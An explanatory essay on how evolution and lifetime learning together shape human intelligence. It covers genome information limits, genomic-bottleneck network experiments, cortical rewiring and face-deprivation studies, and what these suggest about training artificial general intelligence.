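# Two-stage learning in human intelligence and what it implies for artificial general intelligence

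## Two kinds of learning and the question for AI

Human intelligence comes from two processes. Natural selection shaped the brain through the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then spends a lifetime learning with that brain. Researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) often treat these as a slow stage of learning that builds the learner and a fast stage in which the learner adapts to whatever world it is born into.

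The account is relevant to AI because engineers also produce their systems by training, and some of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do the range of cognitive work humans can. Whether a single training process could produce AGI depends partly on what each biological stage contributed and partly on what counts as a single process.

Reading is a good skill to start from because people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago. Ventura pointed out in *Let's face it* (2014) that this was too little time for a brain system devoted to written words to evolve. Yet every literate adult has a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to strings of letters. In *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene looked for the beginnings of this patch in ten six-year-olds. They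 scanned each child six or seven times before and during the first year of school, while the children's reading speed and knowledge of letter sounds rose sharply.

Ventura lists properties that could explain why reading uses the same patch of tissue in everyone. Before a person learns any letters, the tissue already responds preferentially to whatever lies at the centre of gaze, belongs to a pathway that recognises things despite changes in how they appear, and has unusually direct fibres to the language areas. The usual explanation is "neuronal recycling", in which reading settles in a circuit that evolved for something older, such as recognising faces or objects. According to *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, reading competes with the older function for space. *The reading brain*, a 2026 review, lists as an open question where the older functions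 go, since people do not lose them when they learn to read.

Part of this equipment may not be unique to humans. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports that the visual cortex of monkeys with no training in letters may already hold a precursor of word recognition. Still, monkeys don't learn to read. So natural selection gave humans something less than the ability to read, but enough for a child to learn it in a few years of lessons.

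### Selection as an outer loop, a lifetime as an inner loop

AI researchers describe this arrangement as two loops. The *outer loop* is a slow search that changes a learner's design between lifetimes or training runs. The *inner loop* is the learning that the resulting system does itself. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, puts natural selection in the outer loop and learning within one lifetime in the inner loop. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire only when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form such cells is innate, while the map they make of any given environment comes from experience.

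The outer loop mainly passes *inductive bias* to the inner loop. Inductive bias is whatever in a learner's design, rather than its data, makes it learn some patterns more readily than others. Griffiths contrasts a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error, and so relies on data, with a newborn gazelle, which runs soon after birth and so relies on bias. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) notes that evolved innateness makes lifetime learning faster and more reliable, but also more constrained.

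The two-loop account is a simplification. Wang describes three timescales of learning: evolution, learning general skills over a lifetime (how to get around cities), and adapting quickly within one task (finding a restaurant in a new city). Training that produces or improves a learning procedure is called *meta-learning*, and in Wang's account people also do it within their own lifetimes.

Calling selection "optimisation" is a modelling choice. Individuals vary, pass on some of that variation, and leave different numbers of offspring. Nothing in this process has a goal or computes a score. Scellier (2020) hedges the comparison in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, writing that selection "can be regarded as" an optimisation process in which, "loosely speaking", the genes are the adjustable parameters and fitness is the objective. The description is useful because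 variants that help their bearers reproduce tend to spread, so organisms come to look like the output of a search. It is misleading where it suggests a fixed target. Environments change, an individual's fitness depends on its competitors, and chance removes many good variants.

With that caveat, the two loops fit a standard form called *bilevel optimisation*, which *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (2017) describes as minimising an outer objective whose value depends on the solution of an inner problem. For a learner with a lifetime (and maximising fitness, where engineers would usually minimise error) one can write it as

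$$\phi^{*}=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[F(\theta_T,e)\big],\qquad \theta_0=I(\phi),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=U_{\phi}(\theta_t,x_t)\quad\text{for } t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

Here $\phi$ is the design, which in biology means the heritable instructions for building a brain. The parameters $\theta_t$ are everything that learning can change, roughly the strengths of the connections between neurons at time $t$. The design fixes their starting values through $I$ and the rule for updating them through $U_{\phi}$. At each step the learner takes in some experience $x_t$ from its environment $e$, and after $T$ steps its life ends. $F$ is the resulting fitness, and $\mathbb{E}_{e}$ averages it over the environments a learner might be born into. The problem is to choose a design that gives a learner high fitness after a lifetime of updating its parameters.

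Only $\phi$ passes to the next generation through the genome. What an adult has learned, $\theta_T$, affects how many offspring it leaves but is lost when the adult dies, unless others have learned it by watching or listening.

The formula also scores the learner only at the end, whereas a real animal breeds, or gets eaten, along the way. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) deals with this in artificial agents by adding up reward over the whole lifetime:

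$$G^{\text{life}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1},$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. An agent can then afford to explore early, at some cost, if the exploration pays off later. In that work $\phi$ is a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so tells a learner what to pursue. The outer loop looks for whichever rule makes the learner do best over its life. A design can thus be very good without containing any facts about the world.

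### Brains and neural networks in outline

The *neocortex* is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, central to perception, planning and language. The *subcortical systems* lie beneath it and include the brainstem, hypothalamus, basal ganglia and thalamus. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain differently in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, last revised in January 2026. His "learning subsystem" consists of the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. It makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, and he thinks its content comes almost entirely from experience. His "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies rewards and other training signals. Some subcortical structures, such as the striatum, therefore belong to the learning subsystem.

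The two stages of learning also don't correspond to an "old" and a "new" brain. Byrnes rejects the triune brain theory of the 1960s and 70s, in which a mammalian neocortex sits on top of a reptilian core, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers half a billion years ago. He thinks natural selection has been elaborating both subsystems ever since.

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple connected units. Its *weights*, which play the role of $\theta$, are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Most training uses *gradient descent*, in which the computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. Where nobody can supply the right answers, engineers use *reinforcement learning*, which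 *Combining meta reinforcement learning with neural plasticity mechanisms for improved AI performance* describes as an agent learning by trial and error to maximise cumulative reward. Many such agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation.

Language models begin with *pre-training*, their largest phase, in which they learn by gradient descent to predict text. Griffiths estimates that one person would need over 5,000 years to speak aloud, without pausing, the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whereas a human has less than a million hours in which to learn everything. After training, a model can still adapt to its current input, such as a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, through *in-context learning*. The weights don't change, and the new information is held in the network's activations, the temporary numbers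 it computes while processing that input. *Continual learning* is the more demanding ability to learn lastingly from new experience after deployment without losing old abilities.

A popular algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Griffiths uses as his illustration, shows both loops at their smallest. Let $\phi$ be a set of initial weights that all tasks share, $L_k$ the error on task $k$, and $\alpha$ the size of a step. The inner loop is one step of gradient descent on each task, and the outer loop adjusts the starting point so that this one step works as well as possible across all of them:

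$$\theta_k=\phi-\alpha\nabla L_k(\phi),\qquad \min_{\phi}\ \sum_k L_k(\theta_k).$$

(Griffiths swaps the two Greek letters.) MAML's outer loop controls much less than natural selection did. It picks only the starting weights, and its designers had already chosen gradient descent as the learning method.

### Three claims inside the two-stage account

The account bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

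1. Selection supplied a learner more than it supplied knowledge.

2. Signals from subcortical systems direct what the neocortex learns.

3. General intelligence needs both stages.

Claim 1 is a matter of degree, and Byrnes holds a version near one extreme. In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he says newborns have various instincts and capabilities but no knowledge, in the sense of a web of concepts that supports prediction and planning. In another chapter of his series, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he separates this from the familiar point that brains are plastic, since a hardwired circuit with a single adjustable setting is plastic but doesn't learn from scratch. Scellier stresses instead that the brain is pre-wired at birth and far from a blank slate. Wang cites the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's proposal that infants have core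 knowledge, about objects and agents for instance, from very early in life.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Wiring that speeds up learning about objects counts as part of the learner. Expectations about objects count as knowledge if they appear without any relevant experience, and researchers can test for them in newborns. The amount of information a genome can carry also limits how much could be innate.

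If the second claim is right, altering the subcortical signals should change what an animal learns, not just how it behaves at the time. Byrnes illustrates the claim by asking why human and squirrel cortexes learn different things if both run roughly similar learning algorithms. His answer, which he admits is oversimplified, is that the human brainstem sends up a reward for high social status, while the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts. The first and second claims could each be true without the other. Subcortical signals might still direct learning in a neocortex full of innate ideas, and a neocortex that began empty might learn mostly by predicting its inputs, with little use for reward.

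Claim 3 has the least support. Humans acquired general intelligence through both stages, but one case can't show that no other route works. Griffiths gives a reason to doubt the claim. He argues that people need strong inductive biases because they have only one lifetime of data, while machine learning systems can usually get more data and so solve in one step a problem that evolution and learning split between them. He likens evolution to pre-training, though other writers match the biological stages to AI training differently.

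The claim that a general learner "needs both stages" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the learner needs what selection produced, such as a good learning rule and suitable rewards, or that it needs a long blind search to find them. The second claim is much stronger. In his essay, Byrnes argues against it from the history of engineering, noting that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds rather than breeding generations of flying machines.

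### What "one training process" can mean

People who ask whether one training process could produce AGI may mean quite different things, and the bilevel formula helps to separate them.

One possibility is that developers train the system for $T$ steps, freeze its weights at $\theta_T$ and release it, so that anything it learns afterwards it must learn in context. To count as AGI, the frozen network would have to keep building new understanding by itself. After an hour with an unfamiliar textbook, for example, it should know a good deal more. Byrnes's essay credits GPT-3 with a store of knowledge and some ability to figure things out, but not with open-ended growth, if only because the model could take in a limited amount of text at once. That judgement was about one early model, and the limit has since risen a great deal.

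Another is a single learning algorithm that never stops, so that $T$ has no fixed end and the same rule keeps changing $\theta$ while the system is in use. Byrnes thinks human learning works this way. Suppose someone believes that demand curves slope down, and then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. They work out a subtler view that reconciles the two, keep it, and build on it later. They learn in the same way in a classroom or on the job. What they learn in the first five minutes on a problem may also be essential to the next five, so occasionally updating a finished model would not be equivalent.

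The phrase can also mean one machine-run process inside code that people designed. Engineers supply $\phi$ by choosing the network's architecture, learning rule and reward function, and the computer runs only the inner loop. Byrnes draws the corresponding analogy, in which the genome matches the source code, learning within a lifetime matches training, and the adult matches the trained model. Evolution is left out because programmers do its job. Letting a computer tune a few settings, such as the number of layers, would not change this much, since people would still write the learning algorithm and understand how it works.

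A system built from human-designed code can either have its weights frozen after training or keep learning. GPT-3 was trained in a single run of such code, and its weights were then frozen. The answer to the question can therefore be yes in one sense and no in another. Byrnes takes roughly this position. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and leave it running, and he doubts that a frozen network will be enough. Someone who counts the engineers' years of trial and error as an outer loop would describe that same system as the product of two stages.

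## How much a genome can specify about a brain

The human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each position holds one of four letters. A choice among four takes two bits, so the whole string can carry at most

$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 0.8\ \text{GB}.$$

People sometimes quote 3 GB instead, which is the size of the sequence stored as ordinary text, with one byte (eight bits) for each letter.

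Now suppose the genome had to list the brain's wiring. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes $\log_2(8.6\times10^{10})\approx 36$ bits, so a list with a target for every synapse would need

$$10^{14}\times 36 = 3.6\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, did the same sum with slightly rounder numbers and put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is a little high.

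The list would be shorter if each neuron's partners came from only 10,000 neighbours. Each address would then take about 13 bits, but the list would still be some 200,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which still makes the list about 16,000 times too long. The calculation also overestimates how much the genome can specify about the brain, since it assumes that every letter is useful for this and none is needed for other organs.

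Only large brains have too many connections for the genome to list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of its connections would take around 60,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

### What follows from the shortfall

The human genome could determine much of the brain's wiring, even though it can't list the connections individually. In Zador's simplest example, one short rule, that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, is enough to wire a grid of any size. Animal brains also seem to reuse modules, so one description can serve for many copies. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a compressed generative model that produces an organism when it runs.

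If growth involved no chance and took in no information from outside, each genome would produce exactly one brain. At most $2^{6.2\times10^{9}}$ wiring diagrams would then be reachable, out of roughly $2^{3.6\times10^{15}}$ that the list could describe, so almost every conceivable diagram would be out of reach. A reachable diagram could still be arbitrarily large and intricate, provided it had a short description. *Lost in translation* concludes from this gap that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. That conclusion also requires the architecture to be too irregular to grow from short rules, which is plausible for individual synapses but much less so for the layout of whole regions.

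Another of Zador's rules is to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays it as well as possible. This short rule specifies a very complicated network, but finding that network requires an enormous search. A small genome could likewise specify a rich adult brain by specifying a learner and leaving the rest to experience. So we can't tell from the genome's information capacity alone whether growth or learning fills in the detail.

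In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argued that people must learn almost all of their knowledge, because the genome is under 1 GB while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. He later added a correction, crediting a reader, Aysja. The number of synapses in an adult brain doesn't measure how much information the brain stores, and converting one to the other is highly uncertain. For example, a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. Byrnes still thinks people must learn almost all of their knowledge, even under extremely conservative assumptions, but he doesn't give the calculation.

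The correction means that 600,000 to 1 is not the ratio of learned to innate information. Some of the detail in an adult's wiring is repetition, which takes few bits to specify. Some of it comes from chance rather than genes or experience, such as which of two equally suitable neighbours an axon reached.

Still, 0.8 GB is not a small amount. Zador compares it to about an hour of streaming video, and as plain text it would be more than a hundred million words. A modest set of innate expectations about objects or other animals would take up very little of it. The genome's limited capacity is therefore good evidence that people don't inherit most of the fine detail in their brains, but almost no evidence for Byrnes's stronger claim that newborns have no knowledge at all.

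Genome size can evolve. According to Zador, the human genome is about average for a mammal, while the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger. He takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, since selection could have produced a bigger one. Another possible reading is that a genome's length is a poor guide to how much it encodes, since lungfish don't appear to inherit 40 times as much behaviour as humans do.

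### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, mainly because animals become competent so quickly. A colt walks within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches. Image-recognition systems of the time needed huge numbers of labelled examples. One that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million, and a child would have to ask a question about every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many. Many AI researchers inferred that children have some powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doesn't rule this out, but he doubts that it can be the main explanation, because other animals have far less time to learn.

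His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ a lot in length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species grew up to dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig, so they can't have learned the design from the animals that raised them.

He also explains why selection would favour such behaviour. Suppose one species is born at 98% of its adult performance and a competitor at 50%, with a month of learning ahead of it. If the two end up equally capable, the first will win, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, turned this into a small simulation, with Zador among the authors. If $p(t)$ is the probability that an animal is still alive at time $t$, and $c(t)$ is the share of problems it gets right,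 then

$$p(t+1)=p(t)\,\big[1-\alpha\,(1-c(t))\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how dangerous mistakes are. Animals with high innate performance replaced the blank slates completely within several dozen generations. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that the model doesn't explain why mammals spend so long helpless after birth.

Zador partly answers this by arguing that learning is useful when it lets an adult do better than instinct alone would, especially where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. The mix of instinct and learning therefore varies between species. Humans are an outlier, with perhaps the longest learning period of any animal, so spiders and deer mice are good evidence about animals in general but much weaker evidence about human thought. On language, Zador says only that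 innate circuitry may provide a scaffold that helps children quickly learn the vocabulary and syntax of whatever language they hear.

In the second half of his paper, Zador proposes that the genome's small size improves what it encodes, an idea he calls the *genomic bottleneck*. In machine learning, a constraint that keeps a model simple is called a *regulariser*. It helps because a model with too much freedom will fit chance details of its data. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then give 42. A genome too small to store a separate solution to every problem might similarly have to store rules that work for many.

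### Putting a network through a bottleneck

That was a conjecture in 2019, and Shuvaev and colleagues later tested it on artificial networks, using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. They gave each neuron in the large network a unique binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing neurons find their partners. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights. Labels for $N$ neurons need only about $\log_2 N$ digits each, so the genomic network can stay small while the network it describes becomes very large.

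They framed the aim as minimising

$$J=E_0(G)+\gamma H(G),$$

where $G$ is the genomic network, $E_0$ is the error that the large network makes *before any training*, $H$ is the complexity of $G$, and $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between the two. In practice they fixed the size of $G$ and reduced the error as far as they could. The procedure was a loop:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.

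2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as its size allows.

3. Replace the large network's weights with this approximation, and start again.

After 500 rounds on each of two image tasks, the large network performed well as soon as the genomic network had generated it. Random guessing would score 10% on both.

| Task | Parameters, large network | Parameters, genomic network | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
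|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92× | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, where the network learned by reinforcement, its performance in the first few games stayed close to a trained player's up to about 3,500-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights in the digit network, its initial score fell to chance. The network's initial ability therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their typical sizes.

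They also expected the compressed networks to learn faster, but on the photographs they didn't. The compressed networks started higher on the learning curve and then followed the same curve as the others. This isn't very surprising, because $E_0$ scores a network before it has learned anything, so nothing in the objective favours fast learning. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) evolved networks that kept changing during their lifetimes, and its results suggest that growing networks from developmental rules could improve learning. Fast learning may need to be selected for separately from good instincts.

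The results on new tasks were mixed. A network whose genome came from handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that both tasks were too simple to teach anything general about images. Going from colour photographs to house numbers worked much better. Training took about one pass through the data instead of 20, the same as when the researchers copied all of the trained weights, though the genomic network had 92 times fewer parameters.

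Transferring weights through the bottleneck worked better than copying them directly only for the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. With just the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the copied version after 4.8. Transferring the last two layers was harmful. So compression helped extract features that were useful elsewhere, but only from the early layers, which were the only ones that had such features.

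The most striking evidence that the bottleneck acts as a regulariser comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward. Trained from random weights, it often learned absurd ways of moving, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. The compressed versions ran normally from the first attempt. Both kinds of cheetah did badly at first when gravity was raised by 50%, but the compressed one recovered much sooner because the other had to unlearn its odd ways of moving. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold.

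The experiments show that compact codes for competent networks exist, at least for simple tasks. But the highest compression was 3,500-fold, whereas fitting a full list of synapses into the human genome would take 600,000-fold compression. The search also worked very differently from natural selection. It used gradient descent in both loops, and each round fed trained weights back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic, though they think the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution.

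Two later papers find related benefits with other designs. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) generated the connections between modules of a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself). The resulting network was more compressible and more robust than directly trained versions on both tasks. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grew networks from a compact set of developmental instructions, and these were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired networks. That comparison rests on only 65 competent random networks, whose weights also followed a different distribution. It also doesn't show whether growth itself matters or whether any compact code would work as well.

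### The newborn zebra

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised a harder case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra runs around after its mother a few minutes after birth, and he said that something this complicated can't be the result of reinforcement learning. He concluded that evolution has some way of encoding the weights of a neural network in DNA, though he has no idea how it works.

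His timing is slightly off. According to Roger Williams Park Zoo's *Plains Zebra*, a foal can stand 12 minutes after birth, walk well after 35 minutes and run after an hour. An hour is still far too short for a foal to learn to run by trial and error.

Birth is a misleading starting point for comparing species, though. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* reports that the age at which a mammal first walks depends closely on how mature its brain is, not on when it is born, and that this maturity depends on adult brain size. Large hoofed animals that have to run at once stay in the womb longer rather than developing their walking circuits early. A foal is therefore born with a much more mature brain than a human baby, which explains some of what looks like a richer inheritance.

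The simulated cheetah gives a very rough idea of whether running fits in the genome's budget. Its controller had 6,092 parameters, which 4.9-fold compression reduces to about 1,240. At 32 bits each, these would take up 5 kilobytes, so a 0.8 GB genome could hold more than 150,000 such controllers. A real zebra has to coordinate muscles, keep its balance and see where it is going, so it needs a good deal more than a cheetah with six powered joints on flat simulated ground, but there is still plenty of room. The zebra's ability to run is therefore not a counterexample to the bottleneck, and explaining it doesn't require the genome to store weights one by one.

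Patel replied, using the 3 GB figure, that DNA can't hold the information for every synapse, so evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm that then learns during life. He later said of evolution, "It gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge." Karpathy agreed that there must be some "miraculous compression" and that DNA encodes learning algorithms, but he still called pre-training a "crappy evolution" that gives AI systems a comparable starting point.

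Byrnes's essay gives a reason why selection might have had the result Patel describes. Almost any task is easier for a learner that already knows more, so a search with no limit on how much it could build in could keep adding answers and never make the learner good at learning. The genome is too small to start a brain off with terabytes of facts about the world, so a brain has to learn in order to understand the world.

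Patel's reply fits human knowledge better than it fits the zebra. A foal's ability to run is a motor skill, a mapping from the state of the body to commands for the muscles. It is not a learning algorithm, nor is it a web of concepts, which is what Byrnes means by knowledge. The simulated cheetah's controller had the same kind of skill. It took in 17 numbers about the body's position and movement and put out six torques. It worked well in normal gravity, but it contained no knowledge of gravity that could be applied to anything else, and under stronger gravity the cheetah had to relearn how to run.

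Some innate responses lie in between. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to a dark shape that grows overhead. In a sense, these animals have inherited a fact about predators, but perhaps in a form that only triggers one kind of response. Shuvaev and colleagues call a spider's ability to build a web "knowledge", while Byrnes would call it an instinct. It is more useful to ask whether the animal can use the same information for a purpose that selection did not prepare it for.

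Many facts, such as the smell of an animal's mother, can't be stored in a genome of any size because they differ from one individual to the next. According to Reader's Digest's *The most precious and precocious babies on Earth*, a newborn zebra stays alone with its mother for a few days while it learns her smell. Selection can provide only an urge to follow and a readiness to learn whom to follow. A genome could easily carry a few facts that hold in every generation, such as that objects persist when they are out of sight, so finding out whether it does takes experiments on newborns.

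## What the neocortex learns and what is in place at birth

Those experiments have to distinguish between parts of the brain. Researchers disagree about whether a newborn's neocortex contains useful circuits, but few doubt that the brainstem does. On the strongest hypothesis, the neocortex starts out as one generic circuit with a learning rule, repeated throughout, and all of its useful content comes from experience.

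### A uniform sheet that learns

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that every part of the neocortex runs much the same algorithm, an idea called *cortical uniformity*. On this view, a region's connections determine whether it handles vision or hearing, rather than its internal design. Nobody takes this quite literally, since regions differ in thickness, types of neuron and number of layers. Jeff Hawkins, one of the idea's best-known advocates, points out that Mountcastle knew about this variation, and sees the issue as how much the regions have in common.

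Byrnes's "learning from scratch" is a separate claim. A system learns from scratch if its outputs initially help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. Byrnes compares the neocortex to a memory system, which is very helpful, but only once it holds some memories. In the bilevel formula, the design $\phi$ can be arbitrarily elaborate, but the starting parameters $\theta_0$ must be useless.

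This leaves a lot that can be innate. The genome can specify the learning rule, how stored content turns into outputs, the large-scale wiring between regions, and the learning rates, including when in development each region learns fastest. Byrnes would still call it learning from scratch if the cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doubts it does.

His claim also allows plenty of innate behaviour, as long as other parts of the brain produce it. The mice that react to a dark shape overhead, for example, have a brainstem circuit for detecting birds that connects directly to another for running away. Even a behaviour that depends on learning from scratch can be innate in the ordinary sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could then learn to sing by trial and error,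 and every bird of its species might end up with much the same song.

Byrnes's claim doesn't depend on uniformity, but he thinks uniformity is good evidence for it. Adult regions do very different jobs, and if their circuits are nearly the same, the differences must come mostly from what each region has learned. He adds that there is a gradual transition between three-layered and six-layered cortex, which you would expect if both run one algorithm with different settings rather than two unrelated algorithms.

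He also argues from small-scale wiring that looks random. Many cortical areas have tiny granule cells that seem to mix nearby input signals in arbitrary combinations. If the combinations really are arbitrary, downstream neurons can't use them without learning what they mean. A reader who builds models of the developing visual cortex objected that neighbouring granule cells in sensory cortex receive similar inputs, so even random mixing would leave a pattern that evolution could have wired the next layer to use.

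Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from having assumed the hypothesis for years without hitting a dead end. That is weak evidence for anyone else, because we don't know how well someone equally inventive would have done with a rival assumption.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

The most direct test of uniformity is to give a region input that normally goes elsewhere. Ferrets are suitable because they are born before fibres from the thalamus, the main relay for sensory signals, have grown into the cortex. In the 1980s and 1990s Mriganka Sur's group cut the auditory input to the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, leaving the cortex itself untouched. Fibres from the eye grew into that part of the thalamus, and visual signals then travelled along its usual route to the auditory cortex.

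Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the rewired auditory cortex developed a map of the retina, which is a two-dimensional surface. Normally this cortex has a map of the cochlea, the organ of hearing, which is arranged along a single dimension of pitch.

Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex also learned to pick out edges. Many neurons in normal visual cortex are *orientation-selective*, meaning they respond best to edges at a particular tilt. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, recorded from 42 neurons in rewired auditory cortex and 48 in normal visual cortex, and found no detectable difference in how sharply the two groups were tuned to tilt.

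Sur's group also tested whether the animals could see with their auditory cortex, which the findings above do not show. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go left for lights shown to the normal hemisphere and right for sounds (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light even though the auditory cortex was processing it.

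Their vision through this route was less acute than normal. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* agrees with earlier critics that this makes it a different function from ordinary sight, so the experiment doesn't show that two kinds of cortex can do the same thing. But the lower acuity may come from the input rather than the cortex. The rerouted optic fibres seem to be mostly of a type that carries coarse detail, and normal visual cortex might do no better with the same input.

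Blindness provides a natural version of the experiment. In people who have been blind from an early age, reading Braille by touch activates the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Later brain-imaging studies found that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to spoken language, and responds more strongly to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. Izraeli (2002) found that in hamsters blinded at birth, sounds came to activate brain areas that normally receive visual input.

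Tissue may respond to language without having taken on a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reviewed many of the classic studies and found problems with their methods and concepts. They think losing one input more likely strengthens connections and abilities the tissue already had. For instance, visual cortex in sighted people already receives signals from elsewhere in the cortex, and blindness might just make them easier to detect.

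That objection is stronger against the studies of blind people than against the ferret experiments. Sharma and colleagues found no visual response in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets, so there was no obvious visual ability for the surgery to uncover. A sceptic would have to say that auditory cortex has a hidden capacity to extract edges from images, but a capacity to extract edges from any image-like input is close to Mountcastle's idea.

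### Monkeys that had never seen a face

The ferret experiments concern simple visual features, and innate content might be more likely for something as important to a primate as faces. Adult monkeys have a row of *face patches*, regions that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, in roughly the same places in every animal. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques whose keepers always wore welding masks. The monkeys lived behind a curtain, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. They had toys and furry surrogate mothers that moved, and people played with them several times a day.

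Brain scans at several months of age showed four or five strong face patches in normally raised monkeys. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses to faces or none. They had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in about the usual places, and their hand patches were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. So the deprivation hadn't damaged their visual cortex in general.

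Arcaro and colleagues admit that experience might be necessary for maintaining face patches rather than forming them, in which case the deprived monkeys could have been born with patches that withered from disuse. Deprivation experiments often face this problem, but the team points out that nobody has found such patches in newborns. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four normally raised infants, two of them closely from ten days of age, and the patches emerged gradually over about the first six months. If the patches were innate, they would have to wither in the deprived monkeys before the age at which they become visible in normal ones.

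It is less certain that an interest in faces is innate. Given pictures containing both faces and hands, all four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three monkeys raised without seeing faces looked more at the hands. However, according to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred them. Arcaro and colleagues noted that those macaques' preference was not statistically significant.

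Their own test is also inconclusive. They waited until the monkeys were 90 days old before showing them any faces, to avoid interrupting the deprivation, so they could have missed an early preference that fades without exposure. An innate preference could also come from the brainstem, in which case it would not be evidence of what the cortex contains at birth.

An experiment on an artificial network makes the monkey result more surprising. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Face-selective units still emerged, though they were less specific to faces than usual, and the network could still tell faces apart. Features learned from other objects were apparently enough for both. So even if the deprived monkeys had developed face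 patches, that wouldn't have shown that evolution put them there.

### Areas that form before any input arrives

In the 1980s, Pasko Rakic and Dennis O'Leary proposed opposing accounts of how the cortex divides into areas. In Rakic's *protomap*, cells carry information about their future area from the time they form. O'Leary's *protocortex* is a sheet that starts out nearly uniform and gets its areas from the fibres that grow into it. The ferret experiments look like good evidence for O'Leary's account.

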